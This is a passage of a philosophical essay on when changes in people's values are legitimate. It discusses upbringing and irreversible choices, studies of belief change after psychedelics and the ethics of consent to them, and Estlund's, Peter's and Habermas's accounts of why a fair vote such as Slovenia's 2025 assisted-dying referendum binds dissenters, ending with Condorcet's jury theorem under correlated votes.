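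Anne Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether it is a problem. For the refugee picture, that means asking separately whether the picture misled the woman, whether anyone hid their aims from her and whether anyone punished her for disagreeing.

What happened afterwards also matters, because a week of grief is not a lasting shift in values. Slovic and colleagues found that the new empathy faded fairly quickly. But The Conversation's *Refugee crisis* describes an analysis of tweets in which support for refugees lasted as long as people kept discussing them. Those who kept tweeting may have cared more to begin with. But if the discussion sustained the support, people had some chance to hear objections and change their minds again, which the picture alone did not give them.

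### An upbringing that nobody chose

Young children cannot direct their moral education or judge when to stop it, and adults who revise their values do so with habits and concerns they got from other people. If every legitimate value had to come from a self-directed process, nobody would have any. Ammann leaves parenting and education for later work, but any version of the test has to deal with them.

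The obvious fix is to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to direct later changes to their values. Suppose two schools both teach that war is always wrong. One has its older pupils read the best arguments for armed resistance and invites a soldier to answer questions. The other hides those arguments, and its pupils know that their families will cut them off if they join the army. Neither school asked its pupils at age five whether they wanted to be taught this, but only the first gives them more control as they grow up.

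However, this repair relies on a judgement about outcomes, since it rates the schools by the abilities their pupils end up with. It also leaves open which methods the schools may use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her better at critical reflection. The teacher arguably reduced the student's autonomy for a while but increased it overall. This makes the manipulation easier to excuse, but the teacher should still have tried telling her why the class was worth taking.

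Like Bina's standard of agency, the repaired test is not neutral. Strike (2004), in *Is Liberal Education Illiberal?*, argues that liberal education is illiberal, and that it is hard in practice to do more for the ways of life that liberal culture disadvantages. Ammann uses Kant's test, on which people should treat others as they would want everyone to act, to argue that anyone who wants to remain free to change their own values should protect that freedom in others. This might persuade some parents who object to lessons in questioning everything, but not those who would happily give up that freedom to keep their faith. The repaired test also has trouble with a pupil who is free to leave but has learned never to want to, which would be an adaptive preference.

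### Changes that cannot be stopped halfway

Some adults choose changes they cannot reverse, such as having a child. Parenthood is also a common example of a transformative experience, one whose value people cannot fully know until they have had it. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, says that she rejects the idea that people make a single decision and the change then happens by itself. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, describes how people approach parenthood gradually, by imagining it, learning about it and spending time with children. The moment when a couple says "let's go for it" is only one step. So although they cannot undo the birth, they may have had years to slow down, turn back or ask more questions, which would give them more control than a single blind decision.

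In the discussion of Ammann's essays, one reader argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person cannot correct its course. He compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would risk injury. He would judge the change by whether the person would endorse it both now and as an idealized future self who knew more and had thought longer.

Ammann saw the appeal of this, and agreed that people may sometimes be better off if they can commit to a change for a certain period. But she was wary of relying on the idealized self. A person may have several idealized selves who disagree, and in practice nobody knows what they would accept.

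Her reply is stronger against some bridge cases than others. A walker who knows that the bridge has no exits and steps onto it anyway has directed the change, and Ammann's test can allow for that. The case is different if somebody else pushes the walker on, reasoning that the walker will be grateful on the far side. The surgeon in Sun's example, who reshaped a patient's nose without permission, could also have argued that the patient would be grateful afterwards.

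Ammann admits that her view means giving up some changes that would have been good, which she describes as a kind of "limited ambition". If a button could make everyone in the world peaceful, pressing it would be illegitimate unless it somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts this loss because she thinks that abandoning legitimacy risks much worse. Another reason for caution is that if the button's designer had misunderstood what peace requires, there might be nobody left who was inclined to object. But people dying in a war now could fairly say that they are the ones harmed by this caution.

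Being able to stop is not always enough, either. Another reader imagined a pill that earns the person who takes it a million dollars but makes them one per cent more like a mass murderer. They can always refuse the next pill, but each one they take makes them less likely to. A judge who checked only whether each choice was voluntary would miss this effect.

### Questions to ask about a real case

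Suppose Mara, a student who eats meat, moves into a house with four vegans. A year later, she thinks eating meat is wrong. Nobody drugged her or lied to her, and she didn't set out to change her mind. Real cases are more often like hers than like Elsa's, and the answers are often unclear.

| | What to ask | An unclear answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Was what she learned true, and did it give her a fair picture? | Her housemates showed her real footage, but from the worst farms they could find. |
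| **Pressure** | What would it have cost her to keep her old view? | Nobody told her to stop eating meat, but they teased her whenever she cooked it. |
| **Concealment** | Did she know that they were trying to change her mind, and why? | They hoped to convert her and never said so, though she could have guessed. |
| **Alternatives** | Could she hear other views and live differently? | She had friends who ate meat, but she saw less of them as the year went on. |
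| **Reversibility** | Could she have stopped along the way, and could she go back now? | She can buy a sausage whenever she likes, but the smell now makes her feel sick, and most of her friends live in the house. |

The answers affect one another. The footage from the worst farms matters less if Mara also visited an ordinary one, and the teasing matters more if she had nowhere else to eat. It also helps to know what she does after moving out. If she argues about it with her brother, who keeps cattle, and still thinks that eating meat is wrong, there is less reason to think the house caused her view. If she is eating meat again within a week, the teasing may have been the main influence on her, or she may just not know how to cook without meat.

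## Values changed by psychedelic drugs

Unlike Mara, who never set out to change her mind about meat, someone who takes a psychedelic drug may hope to come out of it a different person. Psychedelics, such as psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), LSD and DMT, temporarily alter perception and the sense of self, and many users say afterwards that they see the world differently. Such a change is hard to judge by its process because most users choose the drug freely but don't reason their way to the new view. On Ammann's test, they direct the decision to take the drug but very little of what happens in the next few hours.

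### What users report before and after

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony, such as an ayahuasca retreat. They asked whether everything is physical, whether other realms exist and whether all things have minds. The survey drew 866 people, but the main before-and-after comparison covers only 122. Four weeks after the ceremony, this group had moved away from physicalism by a third of a standard deviation, and after six months by almost half, which is a small to medium effect. People taking a psychedelic for the first time moved further. These metaphysical beliefs can affect moral ones, since someone who comes to think that trees have minds may object to felling them.

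Researchers find larger changes when they ask people to remember what they used to think. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* describes a survey in which the share of respondents who believed in God or some ultimate reality rose from 29% before a psychedelic experience to 59% after it. But the researchers had advertised for people whose beliefs had changed.

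Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, recruited people who were about to take psilocybin and did not mention beliefs in the advertisement. Of the 657 who answered both times, 46.1% were believers beforehand and 46.6% two to three months later. Their views on materialism and dualism hardly changed either. Before taking psilocybin, they also attributed more consciousness to animals, plants and objects than people in the earlier survey remembered doing. Either people exaggerate how different their old views were, or the earlier survey attracted people who had been more sceptical to begin with.

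The study did find one change, a rise in average agreement that some insects are conscious, from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to +3. This matters morally because most people think they owe more to a creature that can feel. However, the study had no control group, most participants had taken psychedelics before, and nearly 8,000 people had filled in the first questionnaire.

The ceremonies may explain why Timmermann and colleagues found a shift in metaphysical beliefs and Nayak and colleagues did not, since few people in Nayak's study took the drug in a ceremony. At the retreats, people who felt emotionally in step with the group changed more, and the strength of this link depended on how inclined they were to conform to their peers. Timmermann and colleagues did not measure what the organisers or other guests believed, so they cannot say whether participants picked up their new views from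 the people around them.

### Which results survive a control group

Timmermann and colleagues also put some of their questions to patients in a depression trial, 30 of whom received psilocybin and 29 escitalopram, a common antidepressant. The psilocybin group moved away from physicalism by 0.45 of a standard deviation. The escitalopram group moved the same way by 0.2, which could easily be chance. But the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. On an ordinary two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

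The evidence about politics began with a tiny study, *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018). It compared seven patients with severe depression who took psilocybin with seven healthy people who took nothing. Participants rated statements such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority" from 1 to 5. A week after treatment, the patients' average rating had fallen from 2.89 to 2.43, but the margin of error included no change. The patients were also less depressed by then, which might itself have changed their answers.

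Carhart-Harris also helped test the finding again. In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) used the same five statements with 269 people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, 28 healthy volunteers, and the 59 patients in the escitalopram trial. They found no significant change in any group. In the trial, the average score went from 2.24 to 2.21 with psilocybin and from 2.18 to 2.12 with escitalopram. Simonsson and colleagues point out that their participants were not very authoritarian at the start, so their scores had less room to fall.

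The strongest controlled evidence that psychedelics change values comes from people's own ratings of the change. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or 10 mg or 25 mg of psilocybin. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how their values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average rating for concern for others was 0.66 in the 25 mg group and 0.15 in the placebo group. Both psilocybin groups also reported more appreciation of life and self-acceptance.

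But the same trial also measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, and the groups did not differ on either. The scales may have missed a real change, or people who have had an overwhelming day may expect to have changed and so report that they have. Most participants could surely tell whether they had taken the drug, so the placebo did little to equalise their expectations. The best-supported finding is therefore that people who take psilocybin believe their values have changed.

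### The study of clergy

*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave psilocybin to religious leaders who had never taken a psychedelic. The 13 who took it early reported greater improvements in their religious practice, their attitudes to their religion and their effectiveness as leaders than the 16 who were still waiting. Sixteen months after the second psilocybin session, 96% of the 24 people who had completed both ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives.

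People on a waiting list know that they haven't had the treatment yet, so this comparison cannot separate the drug's effects from the effects of participants' hopes for it. Those hopes were probably high. Pollan, in *This is Your Priest on Drugs*, reports that the advertisement invited clergy to a study of "Psilocybin and Sacred Experience". Hunt Priest, an Episcopal minister, took his capsule from an incense burner shaped like a chalice. He told Pollan that when he admitted to being nervous, he took his guide's reply to mean that he was about to meet God. The statistician Andrew Gelman remarked that if you tell people they will have a sacred experience, some of them will. According to Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published*, the published study acknowledges that this language could have biased the answers.

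The university's ethics board found more serious problems. Two people had worked on the study without the board's approval, and one of them was also a funder. Another funder had led the analysis of the interviews, and nobody had told the board that this person held both roles. One source of funding, the CSP Fund, succeeded an organisation that wanted to make "direct experience of the sacred more available to more people". A volunteer deciding whether to trust a guide would want to know that some of the people running the study hoped for a particular kind of experience, though none of this shows that anyone faked the results.

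An older experiment suggests that expectation and setting alone don't explain the mystical experiences people report on psychedelics. On Good Friday in 1962, as Pollan recounts, twenty volunteers, mostly Protestant divinity students, took psilocybin or a placebo and listened to a sermon in a chapel basement. Eight of the ten who took the drug reported powerful mystical experiences, compared with one of the ten who took the placebo. But nobody took the drug in an ordinary room, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chapel added.

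The clergy changed in different directions. An Orthodox priest who had come to hate the liturgy found it meaningful again. Sughra Ahmed, the only Muslim in the study, felt closer to God than ever but drifted away from prayers and rituals, and lost what little tolerance she had for misogyny. Rita Powell, an Episcopal priest, experienced what she called "the abyss" and declined a second session.

### Loosened beliefs and false insights

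The best-known explanation of such changes is in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019). It starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what is causing its sensations. *Learning to Let Go* explains that some of these predictions are momentary, such as the belief that one is looking at a tree, while others are abstract and very stable, such as beliefs about what kind of person one is. Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that psychedelics weaken the stable beliefs, so that new experiences can change them.

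Some early evidence supports the theory that psychedelics relax beliefs. According to *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, healthy volunteers who took 25 mg of psilocybin became less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves, and those whose confidence fell most tended to gain most in well-being. If a man is so certain he is worthless that no evidence can change his mind, loosening that belief may make him more responsive to reasons. But the theory doesn't imply that a better belief will replace the old one. Timmermann and colleagues found that some people who had been undecided about whether everything has a mind became convinced that it does.

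A strong feeling of discovery is poor evidence that a new belief is true. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes two experiments in which people solved anagrams after seeing lists of related words. When an anagram looked like a word that fitted the list but was not the solution, people often had an "Aha" moment about the wrong answer. These false insights felt weaker than true ones on average, so the feeling is still some evidence of truth. The participants had not taken drugs, however, and a psychedelic might make a false insight feel much stronger.

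*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* quotes a volunteer who had just taken DMT and felt he had learned that reality consists of a fossilised, silicon-based goo and that the Earth's forests are a beautiful simulation. Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest that the most pragmatic course may be to accept such experiences as "psychologically real". This doesn't help the volunteer decide whether to believe what he felt he had learned, though it may be sensible advice for a therapist who doesn't want to upset a patient.

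### Psychedelics and extremist politics

In the 1960s, many people expected LSD to make its users peaceful and suspicious of authority. Charles Manson gave it to followers who later committed murder for him. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own LSD for initiation rites, and in 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* (Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot, 2021) discusses people who stayed authoritarian after taking psychedelics or became more radical after using them heavily. It argues that the drugs can contribute to a shift in any political direction, depending on the person's outlook and surroundings.

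These cases are strong evidence against the idea that psychedelics reliably make people gentle and liberal. They don't show that LSD caused the violence, since other cults have killed people without it. But they fit a suggestion that Simonsson and colleagues discuss, that psychedelics may amplify the politics around a person at the time. If so, a study of volunteers recruited through a university website is weak evidence of what the same dose would do in a militia's training camp.

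### Consenting to an unknown change

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love it and would never go back, but becoming vampires has changed their tastes. The person can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, which makes the experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative, because it would change what the person cares about.

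People often make a big decision by imagining how each option would turn out and choosing the one they value most. Paul argues that this method fails for a human deciding whether to become a vampire, who cannot imagine being one and doesn't know whether to judge that life by human values or by a vampire's. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life and the new preferences would be like.

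Informed consent seems to require knowledge that Paul says is missing. A doctor can describe the nausea, the likely length of the session and the chance of panic, but not what it will be like for this patient to feel that a wasp is conscious. This alone doesn't make consent invalid. People agree to heart surgery without knowing what recovery will feel like, and they can accept a risk while aware that they don't fully understand it.

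The change in values is harder to deal with. A woman who prays every day might regard giving up prayer as a serious harm before the session and as no loss afterwards. Asking her later whether she is glad can't settle which view should count. The patient's reason for taking the drug matters too. Hunt Priest answered an advertisement about sacred experience, so a changed faith was roughly what he had volunteered for. Someone who takes psilocybin for depression has asked to feel better, and may be dismayed to stop being an atheist. Nayak and colleagues point out that some patients could regard such a change as a personal harm, and that it could affect their relationships.

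Some people also find the change itself distressing. *Learning from boundlessness* describes a survey of 90 users in which 64% called their transformation positive, 24% called it mixed, and four people called it negative. *Navigating groundlessness* is about people who suffered "ontological shock", distress at no longer knowing what is real.

### Disclosure and suggestion

Timmermann and colleagues say researchers and clinics may have a duty to mention possible belief change when they ask for consent. Nayak and colleagues think fears of conversion are probably exaggerated but still want participants to know about the possibility. They also warn that organisations could use psychedelic therapy to convert people to a religion or a political ideology.

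Telling people that a psychedelic may change their beliefs can lead them to expect a change. An honest disclosure form would therefore also have to state that many users report no change, that people have moved in different directions, and that researchers disagree about how common each outcome is. Clinics could also record patients' values in writing before treatment, since people seem to misremember their old views.

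The therapist's conduct during the session matters even more, because psychedelics make people more suggestible. Matthew Johnson, who co-authored the clergy study and later took his concerns about it to the ethics board, warned in 2020 about clinicians who impose their own spiritual beliefs on patients. Nayak and colleagues also urge caution about adding religious content to treatment. An easy first step would be to remove the chalice and the small Buddha statue that stood on a bookshelf in the session room at Johns Hopkins.

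A therapist can influence people by trying to comfort them. Powell complained that a guide at New York University kept assuring her that psilocybin experiences were good and beautiful while she was facing what seemed to be nothingness. Saying nothing doesn't fully solve this problem. Ahmed felt that the team at Johns Hopkins collected its data but then did too little to help her make sense of what had happened. She wished she could have discussed it with people who looked like her. Afterwards, a patient could meet someone who has no stake in the treatment, and perhaps also someone from their own community who is free to disagree with the patient.

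### Three verdicts

One could say that a change in values is legitimate if the person consented to the drug. This standard preserves adults' right to take risks with their own minds, and it explains why it is wrong to slip LSD into someone's drink. But agreeing to take a drug doesn't mean agreeing to whatever one believes the next day, especially if a guide has been making suggestions in the meantime. The standard would also make the change legitimate when someone voluntarily joins Aum Shinrikyo, knowingly takes the drug and comes out worshipping the leader.

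Calling a drug-induced change in values illegitimate because reasons played no part in it rules out too much. People become kinder after a bereavement or a serious illness, and hardly anyone asks them to go back to their old values just because no argument was involved. This also assumes that the old view was reasoned, but a depressed man's certainty that he is worthless is often not based on reasons.

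The third verdict is that the change is provisional until the person has tested it by reflection. Suppose a man takes psilocybin for depression and afterwards feels sure that wasps are conscious and that he shouldn't kill them. His feeling doesn't prove that wasps are conscious, but over the next few months he can read about insect nervous systems, listen to a biologist who disagrees, and see whether he still holds the view when he finds a nest in his roof. If he keeps it for reasons he can explain to someone who has never taken the drug, it no longer depends on the session. The volunteer who saw the silicon goo would find it much harder to give such reasons.

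This test seems the best of the three, but it is not an independent check, because the man reflects with a mind that the drug may have altered. If all his new friends come from the retreat, he may also hear few objections. The test works better for some beliefs than for others. He can look for evidence about wasps, but if he has come to care less about his career and more about strangers, there may be no fact that would show him to be wrong. He can still ask whether the change is hurting his family, and whether he would accept it if it had come from a book. Even if the new view passes the test, a guide who planted it while he was drugged has still wronged him.

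## Why a fair collective decision can bind those who disagree

A man who comes to think wasps are conscious can leave the nest in his roof alone while he makes up his mind. But a country deciding whether doctors may help patients end their lives needs one law before everyone has finished thinking, so some people will have to live under a law they believe is wrong.

Slovenia made such a decision in 2025. In July its parliament passed a law on assisted dying, which voters had supported in an advisory referendum the year before. The law would have let mentally competent patients with no chance of recovery, or in unbearable pain, take a lethal drug if two doctors approved. Opponents collected more than 40,000 signatures and forced a binding referendum. About 53% of those who voted rejected the law, on a turnout of nearly 41%, according to Euronews' *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law for terminally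 ill patients in referendum* (2025). The result barred parliament from voting on another bill on the issue for twelve months, according to JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025).

A Slovenian doctor who voted for the law and has a patient who wants to die could accept the result by changing her mind. Or she could still think the majority was wrong, but refuse to give her patient the drug because the majority decided against it. If the referendum had authority, she has a duty to do at least the second.

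### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Ana might object that she has sat with dying patients and most voters haven't, so she knows better than they do. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what the law should be. But he denies that this gives them a right to decide for everyone else, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He says that even a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from medical knowledge.

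Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from somewhere else. Estlund holds that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Suppose one religion is true. If knowledge gave a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone who honestly doubted it, and Estlund thinks this would be wrong. But he doesn't count every objection. For example, he gives no weight to objections to political equality from people who believe their own race should rule the others.

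The same requirement excludes milder forms of rule by the wise, such as John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. As Trejo-Mathys explains in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, Estlund replies that educated people may share some bias that nobody has identified yet, which could do more harm than their education does good. If this suspicion is reasonable, even if it is false, Mill's scheme is not acceptable to all qualified points of view.

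Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified, and Estlund leaves the details open. Trejo-Mathys recalls that when Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's suffrage, a writer in the *Edinburgh Review* answered that people would soon demand votes for their dogs. The writer evidently thought her view too silly to argue against. Feminists and abolitionists struggled for a long time before others treated their views as reasonable. Anyone applying Estlund's test to a past moral change should check whether others had disqualified the people with the most at stake.

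### Coin flips and juries

Even if nobody may rule on the ground of knowing better, fairness alone may not explain why a vote binds people. Estlund points out that flipping a coin is also fair, since it gives everyone the same influence over the result, namely none. If Slovenia had held its campaign as usual and then tossed a coin on polling day, few people would think that Ana had as much reason to obey the result of the toss as to obey the vote. Estlund suggests that we want a decision to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent. If so, voting matters partly because it is more likely than a coin toss to produce the right answer.

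His model is the jury trial. If a properly run trial ends in an acquittal, the neighbours may not punish the defendant themselves, even if they are sure he did it. If it ends in a conviction, the jailer may not let the prisoner go, even if he thinks the prisoner is innocent. Within limits, these duties hold even when the verdict is mistaken. But they would not hold if the jury drew lots. The verdict binds people because evidence, cross-examination and discussion tend to produce correct verdicts.

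Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way, including many unjust laws, though not the worst. He calls this view epistemic proceduralism. It requires democracy to do better than chance and to be the most accurate method, or close to it, among those acceptable to all qualified points of view, even if some method outside that group would be more accurate.

To show that democracy does better than chance, Estlund uses a list of evils that nearly everyone recognises, which Trejo-Mathys gives as famine, hunger, genocide, war, and political and economic collapse. If democracies avoid these much better than random choices would, we may hope that they also do well on lesser matters. That hope is weak for assisted dying, because the two sides in Slovenia disagreed about what success would be, whereas everybody wants to avoid a famine and can therefore see whether a government has succeeded.

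### Consent that it would be wrong to refuse

The fact that a procedure tends to be right doesn't explain why people have to obey it. A newspaper columnist may usually be right, but nobody has a duty to do what she says. Estlund explains the duty to obey through what he calls normative consent. If it would have been morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority when asked, you are bound as though you had agreed. Otherwise, he argues, people could escape an obligation by behaving badly. He doesn't extend this to invasive acts, so a surgeon could not use it to excuse an operation that the patient had refused.

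Estlund illustrates the idea with an imaginary society called Prejuria. Its people agree on what is forbidden and how to punish it, but they have no courts, so they punish anyone they believe is guilty. Some innocent people suffer, and some thieves suffer several times for one theft because their punishers don't know about one another. Then a few citizens set up a workable jury system. Estlund thinks the others would be wrong to refuse its authority, since everyone has a duty to do their fair share to end such a disaster. He makes the same argument for democracy.

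One might object that a man who wrongly refuses to make a promise still hasn't made one. Estlund could perhaps stop appealing to consent and say that people simply have a duty to support a decent solution to a serious shared problem. Ana could accept that and still say that Slovenia would not have become Prejuria if it had left this one question to patients and their doctors. Estlund would presumably answer that authority belongs to the system as a whole. If everyone could exempt the questions they felt most strongly about, the system would settle very little.

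### Peter's conditions for a fair debate

Fabienne Peter, another political philosopher, agrees with Estlund that a fair procedure should involve applying intelligence, but thinks he is wrong to judge procedures by how often they find a correct answer. Peter (2008) argues in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that a decision is legitimate if people made it under conditions that were fair both politically (in how they shared power) and epistemically (in how they treated one another's claims to knowledge).

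She has two main reasons for doing without an independent standard. One is that people disagree, often with good reason, about what a good society would be like. She follows the economist Amartya Sen in seeing people as agents with their own goals, as well as beings whose lives can go well or badly. To respect them, a society has to let them take part in judging the options instead of measuring their good for them and then delivering it.

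The other reason is that discussion helps people work out what the problem is. Opponents of the Slovenian law said the state should provide better palliative care instead. Someone who had seen the issue purely as one of freedom might have realised during the debate that some patients would ask to die because nobody had treated their pain. Peter thinks if we assume there is a correct answer, we tend to treat people who still disagree after the vote as simply mistaken, and may miss what their dissent could teach us.

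Peter also uses this point against the coin-flip argument, because a coin can't help people form their opinions or decide what to discuss. But Estlund's coin replaces only the vote, after the debate is over. She could reply that people would hardly bother to persuade one another if a coin were going to decide. That is a good reason to hold a vote, but it doesn't explain why the result of the vote deserves more respect than the result of a coin flip once the debate has taken place.

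She takes her conditions of epistemic fairness from Helen Longino, a philosopher of science who proposed them for scientific communities. Someone judging the Slovenian campaign could use them as follows.

| Longino's condition | What to ask about the campaign |
|---|---|
| **Public forums for criticism** | Could critics of each side's claims reach the same audience as the people who made them? |
| **Uptake of criticism** | Did supporters respond to the argument about palliative care, and did opponents respond to patients whom such care had not helped? |
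| **Publicly recognised standards** | Did the two sides share any way of settling factual disputes, such as what had happened in neighbouring Austria, which already had a similar law? |
| **Tempered equality of intellectual authority** | Did people get a hearing for what they knew, or for their money, political office or rank in the church? |

None of these conditions refers to a correct answer. But the obvious reason to respond to criticism is that you might be wrong, and it is hard to say what being wrong means without some standard that the discussion could fail to meet. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, Peter (2016) allows for such a standard by accepting that people in a debate are trying to form accurate beliefs, but she denies that the legitimacy of their decision depends on whether they succeed.

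Peter compares two decisions. If a town only needs to know whether a proposed bridge will stand up, and the town engineer knows that it will, a vote would be pointless or even crazy. But suppose experts, politicians and families have all looked at the evidence and still disagree about whether a new minimum wage will cause serious unemployment. Neither side can show that the other has made a mistake. If they regard one another as equally likely to be wrong, she says, each side should become less confident. Since nobody is in a position to settle the question for everyone, it makes sense to discuss it and then vote.

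Peter thinks Estlund faces a dilemma. We can say that democracy tends to reach correct decisions only if somebody can tell which decisions are correct, and then it seems we should let that person decide. Estlund has already answered that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others. But Peter's objection still raises a problem about evidence, because if nobody can tell which answer about assisted dying is correct, it is hard to see how anyone could know that voters tend to find it.

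Peter's own account also has trouble with assisted dying. An archbishop and a secular doctor may each think that the other starts from a basic moral error, and so is more likely to be wrong. Peter suggests that they needn't regard each other as equals, as long as each gives the other some credibility. Many voters probably do give their opponents some credibility, but the most committed people on either side probably don't, and they are the least willing to accept defeat.

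### Habermas and the charge of nihilism

Estlund accuses Jürgen Habermas of "political nihilism", his term for the view that political decisions can be judged only by the procedures that produced them. On this view, Ana could complain that the referendum was badly run, but not that a well-run referendum had reached the wrong result.

Trejo-Mathys argues that this is a misreading. Estlund quotes Habermas as saying that the notion of a higher law belongs to the premodern world. But Estlund leaves out a parenthesis in which Habermas explains that he means a hierarchy of legal orders, such as a divine law above the laws of the state. Just before this passage, Habermas says that a legal order can be legitimate only if it doesn't contradict basic moral principles. And he claims only that a democratic process creates a presumption that its results are rational, which leaves open that they may not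 be.

Estlund and Habermas differ mainly over moral expertise. Estlund accepts that some people know more about morality than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Habermas doubts that there is any such group, because in discourse ethics the people affected have to work out together which norms are justified. On this view, a country can't leave morality to experts the way it can leave nuclear physics to physicists. Trejo-Mathys adds that people could reasonably suspect any training for moral experts of introducing its own bias.

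Habermas holds that people who are subject to a law should also be able to see themselves as its authors. This is hard to say to Ana, who voted the other way. She is an author only in the sense that she had the same part as everyone else in making the decision and can still try to change it. Trejo-Mathys thinks Habermas also needs Kant's argument that without public law, people would enforce their own ideas of what is right and so impose their will on others, even if everyone acted in good faith. Prejuria has much the same problem.

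Habermas's defenders disagree about how far he relies on procedure. His official position is that a moral norm is right if everyone affected would accept it under ideal conditions of discussion. Trejo-Mathys objects that people might all accept a norm under such conditions and then find that it harms some of them in ways nobody foresaw. The norm would then be right, because everyone accepted it, and also not right, because it isn't equally good for all. Trejo-Mathys therefore prefers to treat agreement as the best available evidence that a norm is right, which brings Habermas's view quite close to Estlund's. *The ideal and reality of epistemic proceduralism* (2017) defends Habermas by arguing instead that Estlund wrongly takes him to value the procedure as an instrument.

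### What Ana owes the majority

On all three views, Ana may keep saying the voters were wrong and campaign for a new law. The views differ on what could release her from the duty to comply.

Estlund would look at the political system as a whole. If Slovenian democracy generally does better than chance, and all qualified points of view can recognise this, one poor campaign would probably not free her from the duty to accept the result, just as one careless jury doesn't free every jailer from the duty to carry out sentences. But if most voters were always selfish and uninformed, he would say that the system lacked the authority he claims for it.

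Peter's conditions apply more directly to the campaign. If rich donors had drowned out one side, or if nobody had listened to the dying, the decision would lack legitimacy even if it were correct. The turnout alone doesn't show that the decision lacked legitimacy. The votes against the law came from only about 22% of the electorate, just above the 20% the rules required, but people who could have voted and chose not to have little to complain about. Patients who were too ill to reach a polling station, and had no other way to vote, would have a strong complaint.

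Habermas would give the result the benefit of the doubt without treating the argument as over. Trejo-Mathys borrows a distinction from the political theorist Simone Chambers between deciding an issue and settling it. A narrow vote on abortion decides the law while people go on arguing fiercely. Slavery is now settled as well as decided, because there is no longer any serious political argument in its favour. In Slovenia, the referendum decided the law on assisted dying but did not settle the issue. The prime minister said that the problem remained, and supporters expected to pass another law one day. A twelve-month bar suits an issue that has been decided but not settled, because the decision lasts long enough to matter and the losing side knows when it can try again.

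Ana's patient has more to complain about than Ana does, because the vote affects how he will die. Whether a majority may decide that for him depends on outcome constraints, not only on whether the procedure is fair.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far, Ana has had reasons to comply but little reason to change her mind. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 seems to give her one. Suppose there are two options, one of them correct, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

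With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 97.7% of the time. On average, 51% of the votes are correct, and in a group this large chance usually moves that share by only about half a percentage point. The majority is wrong only if the share falls by a full point, or two standard deviations. Smaller groups do much worse. Estlund describes a majority of 1,000 such voters as almost certain to be right, but it would be right only about 73% of the time.

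The theorem also implies that when each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often. If each of the 10,001 voters is right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2.3% of the time.

This makes the theorem much less useful to Ana than it looks. About 53% of nearly 700,000 Slovenian voters said no, so voters were right 53% of the time if no was the correct answer and 47% of the time if yes was. According to the theorem, such a large group was practically certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second, but Ana can't use the theorem to work out which case applies.

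### What shared influence does

Real voters are not independent. As *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes, their votes can be correlated because they have talked to one another, use the same sources of information or vote strategically. Let r be the correlation between any two votes. It is 0 if one voter's being right tells us nothing about whether another is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A group of n voters then carries about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

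effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of only 0.01, a million voters are equivalent to 1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.01), or about 100, independent voters. In a group of 100, chance typically moves the share of correct votes by five percentage points, so it makes little difference if each voter is right 51% of the time rather than 50%. The approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a majority of the million only about a 58% chance of being right when each voter is right 51% of the time. Adding another million voters would barely help. If better information made each voter right 55% of the time, with the same correlation, the majority's chance would rise to about 84%.

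Even 58% may be too high, depending on how the influence works. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, discusses a model in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation is the square of the probability of copying, so a correlation of 0.01 means each voter copies the leader one time in ten. About 56% of the votes are correct when the leader is right, but only about 46% when the leader is wrong. With a million voters, the majority nearly always sides with the leader, so it is right 51% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

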